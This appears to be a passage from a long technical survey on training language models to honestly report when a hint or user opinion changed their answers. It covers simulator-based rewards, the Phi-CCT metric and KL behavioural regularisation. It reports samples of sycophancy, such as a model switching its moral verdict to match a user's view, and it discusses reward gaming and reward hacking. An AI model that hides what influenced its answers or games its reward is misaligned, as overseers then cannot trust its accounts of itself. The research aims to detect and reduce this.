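| What the model writes | A coin's bias or a rule, without seeing its own response | Reasoning, then an answer to the question with the cue | An explanation of an answer it has already given |
| Who or what checks it | A formula or a jury | Another language model, which predicts the answer without the cue | A program that looks for the cue in the explanation |
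| What earns reward | Agreement between explanation and response | A correct prediction | Mentioning the cue if it changed the answer, and leaving it out if it did not |

The predictor in counterfactual simulation training is called the *simulator*. If the cue changed the answer, the simulator can usually predict correctly only if the reasoning says so. Falsely saying that the cue mattered would mislead the simulator. The model therefore can't earn a high reward by saying the cue mattered every time, and it isn't penalised for following the cue if it says so.

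In one example, a user asks gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The model answers "no" with her opinion in the prompt and "yes" without it. Before training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was a minor discourtesy. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". From this reasoning, the simulator could now predict that the model would answer "yes" without the user's opinion in the prompt.

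The simulator can often guess correctly from the answer alone, because most answers don't depend on the cue. Hase and Potts therefore run it a second time without the reasoning, and give five times the weight to cases where the reasoning changed a wrong guess to a correct one or the reverse. But the guess made without the reasoning is mostly wrong when the cue did change the answer, and training reinforces the answer along with the reasoning. Too much weight on these cases therefore changes the behaviour being explained, by teaching the model to follow cues more often. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate of following cues roughly constant in sufficiently large models, while a lower weight could reduce it. They also train on some of the model's answers to questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

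Reinforcement learning also needs some good attempts to reinforce, and a model that hardly ever admits to following a cue produces few. To get more, Hase and Potts have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the unsuccessful reasoning, and keep a rewrite only if the simulator then predicts correctly. On MMLU questions with cues, this method reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. The score is a geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue's influence when there was one, and how often it correctly finds none. Reinforcement learning alone also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting hardly changed its length.

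The results were strong for planted cues. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. When a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning, much as with the behaviour updates in Self-CTRL.

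A further experiment suggests why varied changes are harder. Hase and Potts moved the cue into the second question, so the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. The model learned to discuss cues but had to guess which cue would appear, and a comment about the wrong one didn't help the simulator. A model can learn from this reward to disclose an influence only if it has some idea of what will change.

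Cheah and colleagues compute the reward without a simulator. They insert a random word into a question, or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the model's answer changes, the insertion was influential. The model then explains its answer to the altered question, and a program checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word or the person whose opinion it was. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares 16 explanations of each answer and updates the model on the explanations only.

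Phi-CCT, the metric behind this reward, is the correlation across a dataset between whether an insertion is influential and whether the explanation mentions it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) introduced the metric and proved that a model can't expect a score above zero without some information about which insertions matter. The reward for a single explanation doesn't have this guarantee. If most insertions are influential, for example, a model can earn a high reward by always mentioning them. Cheah and colleagues therefore make half the insertions influential, so that any fixed habit earns 0.5 on average.

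On test questions with inserted opinions, Phi-CCT rose from 0.038 to 0.664 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.058 to 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. The gains were smaller for random words. Supervised training on yes-or-no labels had also taught the models to report whether an insertion mattered, but they still failed to mention the insertion when asked to explain their answers freely, which is a good reason to reward the explanation itself.

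An explanation can mention the inserted word without conveying its effect on the answer. In one example, inserting "tutorially" into an answer option about giving directions in a "tutorially organized fashion" changed the model's choice. A trained model earned full reward for writing that the character wouldn't worry about being "organized in a tutorially fashion", though a reader would be unlikely to guess from this that removing the word changes the answer. A simulator would probably have caught this. The program also misses paraphrases, so it can withhold reward from an explanation that does identify the cue. Cheah and colleagues checked for cruder ways of gaming the reward and found no increase in copying from the prompt, although the explanations did get shorter.

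Cheah and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the reward is based on the current model or the starting one. In one passage, they say the model produces new answers to the altered questions at every training step. Elsewhere in the same section, they say the influence labels were computed only once, from the starting model, which matches their list of limitations. The labels were therefore probably fixed, and could become outdated just as supervised labels do. They are also inconsistent about whether the final scores compare explanations with the trained model's current answers or with the original ones. They did not measure how far the answers drifted, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from answers moving towards the old labels instead of from better explanations.

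## What does behavioural regularisation add?

Explanation labels made from a starting model go out of date when training changes the model's behaviour. *Behavioural regularisation* discourages this change by adding a penalty when the model's ordinary answers move away from those of a reference model. In Guo and colleagues' main experiments, the reference is the starting model that supplied the labels.

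The penalty did more than keep the labels roughly true. With it, the trained model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than they fitted the behaviour recorded in the labels, whereas without it they fitted the old behaviour better.

### The full objective

The training objective has two terms:

total loss = average over all pairs (q, e) of −log p(e | q) + λ × average over all x of KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x))

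The first term is the explanation loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the stored label. In the second term, x is an input from the same dataset that asks for an ordinary answer instead of an explanation. The starting model gives the possible answers probabilities p₀, and the model in training gives them probabilities p. The number λ sets the penalty's weight and is unrelated to the λ in Self-CTRL, which divides an update between behaviour and explanations.

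KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = sum over answers y of p₀(y | x) × log [p₀(y | x) ÷ p(y | x)]

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.5 each. Answer A contributes 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), which is 0.376, and B contributes 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.5), which is −0.183. The penalty is the sum, about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is never negative, and it would be zero if the trained model still gave 0.8 and 0.2.

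The KL penalty preserves the model's uncertainty as well as its preferred answer, unlike training the model on its old answers. If the model originally gave answer A a probability of 0.8, training on a recorded answer of A would push that probability towards 1, making the model more confident than it used to be. The KL penalty pulls the probability back to 0.8.

### Two answer keys for the same explanations

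Guo and colleagues measure the penalty's effect with one score for behaviour and another for explanations. *Behavioural Match* is the share of test items on which two models agree with each other both with and without the cue. *Explanation Match* is the share of a model's explanations that exactly match the explanation constructed from a given model's measured behaviour, so both slots of the template must be right.

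Explanation Match has two versions, both calculated on the same set of explanations. *Orig* compares the explanations with the starting model's behaviour, which was also the source of the training labels. *Self* compares them with the trained model's current behaviour, measured by running it again on the test questions with and without the cue.

Self can be the higher of the two. Suppose the old and new answer keys agree on 850 of 1,000 test questions, and the model explains 765 of those 850 correctly. On the other 150, 120 of its explanations fit its current behaviour, 20 fit the starting model's behaviour and 10 fit neither.

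| | Questions | Explanations that fit current behaviour (Self) | Explanations that fit the starting model (Orig) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys agree | 850 | 765 | 765 |
| Answer keys disagree | 150 | 120 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 885, or 88.5% | 785, or 78.5% |

Every label in the training data described the starting model, so a model that had learned to reproduce those labels perfectly would score 100% on Orig and only 85% on Self. A higher score on Self than on Orig is therefore surprising, and Guo and colleagues treat it as the sign of introspective coupling.

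The questions on which the keys agree add equally to both scores, so the gap comes entirely from the others:

Self − Orig = share of questions where the keys disagree × (share of those explained by current behaviour − share explained by old behaviour)

In the example this is 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.133), or 10 percentage points. The gap depends on both how much the behaviour has drifted and which behaviour the explanations follow. Two models' explanations could follow current behaviour equally closely and still show different gaps because one model drifted more. The share of disagreements in which the explanation matches current behaviour is therefore a better measure of coupling than the gap.

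The share of questions on which the answer keys agree can't be lower than Behavioural Match, and it will often be somewhat higher, because an old label can remain true after the behaviour changes. Suppose the starting model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers C with the hint and B without it. The behaviour has changed, but "would change to B" is still a true explanation.

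### Qwen3-8B with and without the penalty

With the penalty, Self was higher than Orig on all three of Guo and colleagues' tasks. Where the two answer keys disagreed, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% on the Reddit verdicts and 63% on refusals.

The refusal result is weaker than the other two. A blind guess would match current behaviour about one time in four on refusals, which have four possible explanations, compared with about one time in eight on hint questions, which have eight (changed or unchanged, and one of four letters). The refusal labels are also noisier. Even so, explanations on this task fitted the trained model better than the starting model on every measure the researchers used.

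The invented numbers above are close to the real ones for the hint task, where Orig was 78.5% and Self about 88%. If the explanations matched current behaviour in 79% of the disagreements, a gap of that size implies that the two answer keys differed on roughly 12–16% of the questions. The coupling result depends on these questions, because on all the others a faithful report and a good imitation of the labels are the same text.

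Self could also be high if training had made the behaviour very simple. For example, a model that came to ignore every hint could truthfully say "would not change" every time. Guo and colleagues checked for this on the hint task and found that each category of behaviour was about as common as in the starting model. They also scored the "would change" and "would not change" explanations separately, using F1, a measure that falls if the explanations miss true cases or make false claims. Both F1 scores were above 88% against the trained model's current behaviour, whereas a model that always gave the same explanation would score zero on one of them. As a further control, they used a second copy of Qwen3-8B to check whether the new behaviour had become easier for any model to explain.

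On the Reddit task, when the trained model's explanations were scored against the starting model's behaviour, the F1 for "would change" was much lower than the F1 for "would not change". When they were scored against the trained model's own behaviour, both were similarly high. Many of the model's apparent mistakes about when its verdict would change were therefore correct descriptions of its behaviour after training.

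When Guo and colleagues trained on the hint questions without the penalty, the order reversed and Orig exceeded Self. The model had learned to give explanations, but they described the starting model better than they described the trained model.

### What happens during training

For each batch in the two hint runs, Guo and colleagues also recorded whether the model's answers still matched the starting model's, whether its explanations matched the old labels, and whether those explanations matched its current behaviour. They smoothed the results to make the trends visible.

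Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted sharply within the first 1,000 training steps, and Behavioural Match fell to about 54%. The explanations matched the old behaviour better than the current behaviour, and this gap widened after the drift. With the penalty, Behavioural Match settled at about 86%. The explanations' scores for old and current behaviour stayed close throughout that run, and the score for current behaviour gradually became the higher of the two. So the coupling between explanations and behaviour grew during training, rather than only being preserved by the penalty, even though the training labels never changed.

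In the run without the penalty, almost all the drift was in the model's answers to questions that included the hint. Its answers without the hint hardly changed. This may be a side effect of explanation training, which repeatedly shows the model a question with a hint and rewards it for naming the answer it would give without one. That habit could carry over to its ordinary answers, so that it starts to ignore the hint there.

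If that is what happened, the model would follow hints less often but continue to report that they had changed its answers. An auditor would then conclude that the model was more easily swayed by hints than it was.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Guo and colleagues repeated the hint training with different values of λ to see how much regularisation the effect requires. Behavioural Match and Self rose over the same range of values. Self exceeded Orig once λ reached about 0.005 and remained higher at the larger values they tested.

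A weight of 0.005 makes the penalty light. Moving the answer probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each would add only about 0.001 to the loss for that question, while giving the correct explanation a probability of 0.4 adds 0.92. Such a small penalty plausibly has an effect because the model doesn't need most of the drift to learn the explanations, so a slight pull in the other direction is enough to prevent much of it. The appropriate weight depends on the task, the learning rate (how large a step each update takes) and how the program averages the two terms, so 0.005 is not a general recommendation.

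Even with the penalty, Behavioural Match on the held-out hint questions was only about 80%, meaning that at least one of the model's two answers had changed on about one question in five. We should expect some drift when the same weights produce both answers and explanations, because a change to the weights can lower the total loss by reducing the explanation loss more than it increases the penalty.

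The penalty also applies to probabilities, while Behavioural Match counts answers. Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49, and training swaps them. If the model gives its more probable answer, it changes from A to B, but the KL penalty is only 0.0008 nats. If training instead lowers A from 0.99 to 0.80, the answer is still A, but the penalty is about 0.18 nats, over 200 times as large. The penalty therefore protects firm answers much better than those where the starting model was nearly undecided, which probably account for many of the remaining changes.

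Some drift is useful for studying coupling. If no answer changed, the two answer keys would be identical, and Self would equal Orig whether the model was reporting on itself or repeating what it had learned about the starting model. Guo and colleagues chose to update all of the model's weights partly because this caused more drift than LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. For the same reason, a penalty in the sweep strong enough to freeze every answer would necessarily close the gap between Self and Orig, and this would not mean that the explanations had become worse.

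The starting model is both the source of the labels and the reference for the penalty, so a larger λ keeps the trained model close to the starting model and also keeps the labels accurate. The sweep therefore doesn't show which effect matters. Guo and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behaviour during training. In the full paper, they drop the "only" from the abstract and report an exception in the appendices.

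### CHIVE's penalty on ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty in their CHIVE training, which teaches a model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its behaviour. They wanted to know whether the training would work better if the model stayed closer to the one the labels describe.

Karvonen and colleagues trained a variant of Qwen3-8B with the penalty on 1% of the training samples. They used general conversations from WildChat and compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Guo and colleagues applied their penalty to questions from the task that the model was learning to explain.

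The penalty kept the model very close to the original. On held-out transcripts, up to the follow-up question, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.03. In the example with two answers, lowering A from 0.8 to about 0.69 would produce a divergence of that size. Karvonen and colleagues compare this divergence to the effect of storing a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs.

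The regularised model also kept its ability to reason at length before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on CHIVE's one-word targets damages this ability because it trains the model to answer without reasoning. This loss would matter to a developer even if every explanation were correct, and a test that uses only multiple-choice answers might not reveal it.

But the penalty did not make the model any better at predicting the effects of edits. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that explanations fitted the current model with regularisation and the old model without it. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. CHIVE's test labels record how the original model behaved, so the score is closer to Orig than to Self. If a model trained without the penalty changed its behaviour but still described the original model accurately, its score would not drop. The penalty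 may therefore have made the predictions more accurate for the trained model without changing the score.

Karvonen and colleagues offer another reason. In their experiments, a different model trained on the same data predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself. If the trained model is mostly using general knowledge of how such models behave, and no special information about itself, keeping its behaviour steady would not give it any more information to use. They describe the run as preliminary, and it used only one model, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

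They still think the penalty is attractive in practice. Developers usually spend much effort adjusting a model's tone, refusals and other behaviour before release. With this kind of penalty, developers could add explanation training at the end, using labels collected from the finished model. The model's behaviour would barely change except in its answers to the follow-up questions, and they wouldn't have to refresh the labels during training. The penalty adds only modest computation, since the original model has to process only the small share of samples that carry it.

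That plan depends on the remaining drift being harmless. A low average divergence over a transcript doesn't guarantee that each behaviour in the labels still occurs at its old rate, because a few important words can shift while thousands of others stay the same. Rerunning a sample of the edits on the trained model would test this directly.

### A steady model can still explain itself badly

The penalty limits changes in the model's behaviour and has no term for explanations. Before any explanation training, Qwen3-8B is the starting model, so its Behavioural Match is 100%, yet its explanations are mostly wrong. Keeping behaviour fixed can keep the training labels true, but the model still has to learn from those labels to explain itself correctly.

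With LoRA, a developer could switch on the added weights only when a user asks for an explanation. Ordinary answers would then come from the same weights as before, with no drift, but the explanations could still be wrong.

True explanations don't show that a model's behaviour has stayed the same. Self-CTRL's behaviour updates can make a stated rule true by changing what the model does. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, this could raise Self, which measures whether the model's account of itself is true, while lowering Behavioural Match, which measures whether it is still the same model in the relevant respects. Someone who wants an honest account of an existing model needs both measurements.

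Both measurements also depend on the inputs the researchers choose. Guo and colleagues penalise drift on the dataset that supplies the explanations, so the penalty doesn't directly protect the model's behaviour in long conversations or on coding tasks. The WildChat penalty covers a much wider range of ordinary use, but rare requests may hardly appear in 1% of the training samples. A model could have a low KL divergence on the tested conversations and still change how it responds to an unusual jailbreak.

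## Which training conditions produce the coupling?

Varying the strength of the penalty did not show whether the coupling depends on staying close to the starting model or on keeping the labels true. Guo and colleagues think the labels matter more. They use *label–self agreement* to mean the share of explanation labels that are true of the model at a given point in training. They hypothesize that high agreement throughout training is an important factor in getting explanations that fit the current model better than the starting one.

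On this view, a label counts as true if it describes what the model in training would do now, whether it came from that model or a different one. Labels the model produced earlier therefore become false once its behaviour no longer matches them.

The main hint runs fit the hypothesis, because coupling appeared only in the run where the penalty kept more of the labels true. But the starting model had also written all the labels in those runs.

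### Making a chosen share of the labels true

To separate the two causes, Guo and colleagues set the agreement directly. Each update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Run the current model on hint questions, with and without the hint.
2. Write the explanation that is true of those answers.
3. With a chosen probability, ν, keep this explanation as the label. Otherwise, replace it with a randomly chosen false one.
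4. Update the weights on these labels, with the penalty still pulling the model's ordinary answers towards those of the starting model.

Each update starts with new labels, so if ν is 0.7, about 70% of the labels are true of the current model throughout training, however much its behaviour has changed.

The researchers trained models at a range of values of ν. At 0.7 and above, Self was higher than Orig. At 0.6 and below, both scores collapsed, so these models had failed to learn to explain, rather than learned to imitate the starting model.

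Behavioural Match with the starting model stayed at roughly 50% across the whole range, so distance from the starting model can't explain why some models learned to describe themselves and others didn't. A model can also change its behaviour a lot and still learn to describe itself. These models had drifted about as far from the starting model as the model trained without a penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better.

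The experiment is less informative about coupling itself. In the original result, labels describing an old model surprisingly produced explanations of the new one. Here the true labels describe the current model, so a model that learns them in the ordinary way will score higher on Self than on Orig. The experiment measures how many random errors this learning can tolerate.

Training also tolerates fewer false labels than it could in principle. At 60% agreement, the true explanation is still by far the most common label for a given kind of question. If the false labels were split evenly among only three alternatives, each would appear about 13% of the time. A model that learned these proportions perfectly and gave its most probable explanation would be right every time. The collapse must therefore come from how the training proceeds, not from a lack of information in the labels.

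One likely cause is the learning rate. Guo and colleagues normally use 0.00001 but ran this experiment at 0.00005 because noisy labels hardly reduced accuracy at the lower rate. Larger steps give each batch of wrong labels more influence before later batches can cancel it out. Every model used the same rate, so the comparison between values of ν is still fair, but the threshold of about 70% may not be the minimum at other rates.

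### Labels from Llama

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced some of Qwen3-8B's explanation labels with labels recording how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, had answered the same questions. They varied Llama's share of the labels from none to all. The penalty still kept Qwen's ordinary answers close to the original Qwen's.

The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of the questions. Even so, Self was higher than Orig at every mixture, including the one with only Llama labels. In that run, the explanations fitted the trained Qwen better than they fitted either the original Qwen or Llama, the model they were supposed to describe.

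Qwen's behaviour didn't become more like Llama's either. At every mixture, its answers matched the original Qwen's on about 80% of the questions and Llama's on about 55%. So the labels can't have become true through Qwen learning to behave like Llama.

Worse labels produced worse explanations. Self fell from 88% with only Qwen's labels to 69% with only Llama's. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers might share one set of explanation labels among models that behave similarly. On these figures, a developer who did this would save the cost of new labels but get more than twice as many wrong explanations (31% instead of 12%), at least with two models as different as these.

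They would expect this decline if Llama's labels act as noise. Where the two models agree, the labels teach Qwen what an explanation should contain, and Qwen can then fill in its own answer even where Llama's differs. It may help that Llama's behaviour is harder for Qwen to learn. Li and colleagues had earlier found that each model explained itself better than it explained the other.

This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold of 70%. Suppose Llama supplies a share α of the labels. Then the share of labels that are true of the original Qwen is

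agreement at the start = (1 − α) × 100% + α × 53%

The share of labels that match Qwen's own behaviour falls below 70% once Llama supplies about 64% of the labels, and is 53% when Llama supplies all of them. Explanation accuracy collapsed at that level in the relabelling experiment, but here Qwen still explained itself correctly 69% of the time.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The Llama run with no foreign labels reproduces the main result of 88%, so it presumably used the usual learning rate, at which noise does little harm. The errors also differ. In the relabelling experiment, any question can get a new random error at any update, whereas Llama's labels are fixed and are wrong only on particular questions, so the others remain clean examples. But Llama's errors follow a pattern that a model could learn, while random errors tend to cancel out over many updates.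 That may be why Llama's labels lowered the result by 19 points at a learning rate where random noise did little harm.

Comparing the run that used Llama's labels with the run that had no penalty shows even more clearly that agreement alone can't explain the results. In the run with no penalty, Behavioural Match fell to about 54%, so at least that share of the labels remained true, and the explanations followed the old behaviour. With Llama's labels, agreement was about as low, but the explanations followed the current behaviour.

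One difference is that the penalty was on in the Llama run, as it was in the relabelling experiment. Holding behaviour steady may help in some way besides keeping the labels true, perhaps because the model can learn to report an answer more easily when that answer isn't also changing. Relabelling at high agreement with the penalty off would test this.

### Larger steps widen the gap

Guo and colleagues present their learning-rate experiment as evidence against their own hypothesis. They trained Qwen3-8B with the original fixed labels at six rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. At higher rates, the model drifted further from the starting model that had supplied the labels, so fewer of the labels correctly described its behaviour. If coupling depended on how well the labels matched the model's behaviour, the gap between Self and Orig should have closed as the rate rose, but it kept growing.

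However, the explanations got worse as the rate rose. Both scores fell, and the gap grew only because Orig fell faster. The main experiments used a rate of 0.00001, which generally gave the most accurate explanations.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each column describes a model tested on 1,000 questions, and the left-hand model comes from the earlier worked example.

| | Little drift | Heavy drift |
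|---|---|---|
| Questions where the old and new answer keys disagree | 150 | 500 |
| Self | 88.5% | 70% |
| Orig | 78.5% | 50% |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| Disagreements explained by current behaviour | 80% | 60% |

The heavily drifted model has twice the gap, but it misdescribes itself far more often. Its explanations also follow its current behaviour less reliably on questions where the two keys differ. Its gap is wider only because the keys differ on many more questions. Choosing training settings to maximise the gap could therefore produce a less truthful model.

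Part of the growth in the real gap is probably of this kind, but that isn't enough to support the hypothesis. More disagreements can enlarge an existing gap, but they can't make the explanations match current behaviour better than old behaviour. At high rates, the explanations still matched current behaviour better, even though many of the labels had become false. Orig also stayed close to Behavioural Match across the sweep. This is roughly what we should see if the explanations mostly described the drifted model, because they would then match the old answers about as often as the model itself did.

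At the lowest rate, 0.000005, there was no gap. The model had drifted least there, so its labels were the most accurate and the hypothesis would predict coupling. The missing gap is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because coupling is hard to observe in a model that has hardly drifted. For example, if the answer keys disagreed on 70 of the roughly 1,400 held-out questions, and the explanations followed current behaviour on 40 of those and old behaviour on 25, the gap would be only about one point.

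Guo and colleagues speculate that large steps push the model to produce explanations with the same internal machinery it uses for answers, regardless of how far its behaviour drifts. They leave the question open.

### Small adapters don't show it

The experiments with LoRA count against the hypothesis more directly. An adapter is the small set of weights that LoRA adds to a model. The model's own weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices, A and B, and uses

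new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here α is a scaling factor, unrelated to Llama's share of the labels above. The *rank*, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for that matrix has about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many, and a rank-256 adapter has 12.5% as many. The rank also limits how complicated the change can be, since B × A can alter the matrix in at most r independent directions.

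Guo and colleagues trained adapters of rank 32, 64, 80, 96, 128 and 256 on the hint questions, with the penalty on. Up to rank 80, Self was no higher than Orig, and sometimes slightly lower. A gap appeared at rank 96 and widened steadily up to 256.

Behaviour drifted at every rank, though less than when training updates all the weights. The low-rank models' labels were therefore mostly true of them, and their behaviour drifted enough for the answer keys to differ. Even so, their explanations matched their current behaviour no better than their earlier behaviour. The researchers conclude that limited drift can't fully explain this result, and that agreement between labels and behaviour isn't the only factor. An adapter with few independent directions may have room to learn the format and the common patterns in the labels, but not to connect the explanation to the process that produces the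 answer. This would fit the results, though the sweep doesn't test it.

The cut-off between ranks 80 and 96 may also depend on other settings. The researchers set α equal to the rank r, so the factor α ÷ r was always 1. Each extra unit of rank adds another term to the change in the weights, so the total change can grow with rank even at the same learning rate. Some of the effect of rank could therefore come from step size, which widened the gap when the researchers trained all the weights.

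Guo and colleagues describe no separate tuning of the learning rate for each rank, so a rank-64 adapter trained with larger steps might show coupling after all. Two other papers on LoRA give reason to take this possibility seriously. In the abstract of *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) question the common practice of treating the scaling factor α as merely a complement to the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) examines 52 papers and preprints on LoRA, and criticises most work on improved versions of the method for taking its settings from earlier studies or tuning them only within a narrow range. A developer who wants to use small adapters should try larger steps before ruling them out.

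### Beyond the hint questions

For Qwen3-8B on Hint-MMLU, the labels don't have to come from the model itself, and the model doesn't have to stay close to its starting point. A large enough share of true labels clearly helps it explain itself accurately, but how large depends on the learning rate and probably on the kind of error. Having mostly true labels isn't enough if the adapter is too small. Every successful run described here included the behavioural penalty, so the penalty could itself be necessary.

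On the Reddit verdicts and the refusals, Guo and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty, and found coupling only when they used the penalty. The relabelling, the foreign labels and the sweeps of learning rate and rank all used the hint questions, so the same numbers may not hold for the other tasks, which have fewer possible explanations and different sources of error.

A threshold would matter most for refusals, because each refusal label is reliable only if the judge model classifies both responses correctly. If the judge were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, only 81% of the labels would be correct even before training changed the model. With a threshold near 70%, the model could drift much less before reaching it than on multiple-choice questions, where the labels start out exact.

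## Do explanations follow when further training changes the behaviour?

Explanation training can change a model's behaviour as a side effect, but most changes come from other training, which can affect behaviour in ways developers didn't intend. If the model's explanations changed too, developers could easily look for these unintended changes by reading them.

The answer depends partly on whether the model acquires the new behaviour during explanation training or after it has ended. Researchers can also avoid training the altered model further and instead attach a separate component, trained on other altered models, that gets it to describe what it has learned.

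### Invented science questions

Guo and colleagues tested the concurrent case with multiple-choice questions about a made-up science. One question is how the "Lomar schema" labels a "sorvian crystal specimen", and the options include Rulven-di and Tilmare-zi. Qwen3-8B could learn the "correct" answers only by training on them.

The researchers mixed these questions and answers into the usual training on Hint-MMLU, with the behavioural penalty on. The model learned to explain how hints affected its answers to real exam questions, and separately learned to answer the invented ones, but it was never trained to explain its answers to the invented questions.

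They then asked the model how its answers to invented questions would change without a hint. Its explanations matched its current behaviour 90.5% of the time on questions whose answers it had learned, and 79.8% of the time on invented questions it had never seen. A model with the same explanation training but no training on the invented science predicted these answers only at chance.

The result on unseen questions needs careful interpretation, because a model that always reported a change would fill the first slot of the template correctly about three times in four, without any information about its own behaviour. The model has no knowledge to draw on for these questions, so it follows the hint. The hint's letter is random, and about a quarter of the time it matches the letter the model would have chosen anyway. In the remaining cases, removing the hint changes the answer.

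The second slot is much harder to guess. Guo and colleagues score it separately as "content match", which checks whether the explanation names the letter the model gives without the hint. The trained model's answers without the hint are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so a blind guess would be right about 25% of the time. The starting model scored 23.8% when given a few worked examples, because it tended to repeat the hint's letter. An explanation counts towards the 79.8% only if both slots are right, so the trained model must have named its own arbitrary choice at least that often.

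Those choices weren't in any label, so the model can't have learned them by imitation. It may work out what it would answer without the hint and report that. This skill is useful but narrower than noticing that the model's behaviour has changed. The invented questions also have the same format and kind of hint as the exam questions. And the comparison model had an obvious handicap on the learned questions, since nobody had taught it the answers.

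### Ordinary post-training data

Guo and colleagues also mixed explanation training with four more realistic collections of text:

| Task the model learned to explain | Additional training data | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hint questions | WildChat | Ordinary chatbot conversations |
| Hint questions | Warm responses | Conversations that GPT-4o rewrote to be warmer and more empathetic |
| Refusals | FineWeb | General web text |
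| Refusals | Direct refusals | Harmful requests, each with a blunt refusal |

Earlier research found that training for warmth makes models more sycophantic. The blunt refusals also differ from Qwen3-8B's usual indirect refusals and long justifications. FineWeb doesn't push behaviour in such an obvious direction. All four mixtures moved the model's behaviour away from that of both the starting model and a comparison model that had only the explanation training.

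In every case, the explanations fitted the model's current behaviour better than they fitted the starting model's. Explanation training with the penalty produces the same gap by itself, so Guo and colleagues needed another test of whether the explanations had followed the additional training. They used the comparison model to explain the new model's behaviour, and it did worse than the new model, so the new model's explanations must have changed along with its behaviour.

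This is encouraging for a developer who controls the whole training mixture, since the old explanation labels remained useful. But each explanation is about one input, so correct explanations of single answers don't show that the model has become more sycophantic overall. To discover that, the developer would have to collect explanations before and after the training and compare how often the model reports that a hint mattered. For multiple-choice questions this saves little computation, because running the model with and without the hint takes only slightly more than asking for an explanation. It might save more where each test needs a long response and a second model to judge it.

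The penalty is also awkward in practice. Guo and colleagues applied it throughout, so it pulled the model's refusals towards their old pattern while the direct-refusal data was changing them. A developer who wants different refusals would probably not want to penalise the model for changing them.

Guo and colleagues also ran general capability tests on two of the four models. The one trained on hint explanations and WildChat stayed within about two points of the starting model on most tests and improved on a few. The one trained on refusal explanations and FineWeb fell from 54.5% to 47.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions, and from roughly 87% to 83% on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. Guo and colleagues call the overall loss mild, but a developer would notice the drop in mathematics. They give no results for a model trained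 on FineWeb alone, so the web text may have caused the losses rather than the explanations.

### When explanation training comes first

Someone who fine-tunes a released model will seldom have the developer's explanation data to mix in. Binder, Chua and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this situation in *Looking Inward* (2024). They first trained GPT-4o to answer roughly 30,000 questions about its own hypothetical answers without writing out any reasoning. For example, the model had to predict the second character of the country it would name after "France, Japan, Portugal".

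The researchers then stopped this training and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples involved a prediction. The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the set. In the paper's illustration, the country GPT-4o names next changes from Somalia to China, so the correct prediction of the second letter changes from "o" to "h".

On held-out prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had moved in the right direction, but at least 43% matched neither behaviour, so an auditor couldn't rely on them.

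Fine-tuning might have made the answers more uniform and therefore easier to predict. To check, Binder and colleagues rebalanced the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would work equally well before and after the change. The predictions still matched the new behaviour better than the old. GPT-4 gave similar results, but the effect was weak in GPT-3.5.

More important for monitoring, the researchers report in their appendix that the models lost the ability to predict themselves when trained on more than 1,000 samples to change their behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this forgetting, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. Post-training usually involves far more than 1,000 examples, so a developer should expect to continue the explanation training during it or repeat it afterwards.

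A later experiment had a much better result. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They first found cases where a cue had changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer but the model didn't acknowledge this in its reasoning. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning to include a statement of the cue's influence, and trained Llama on the edited text. This stage used only two kinds of cue.

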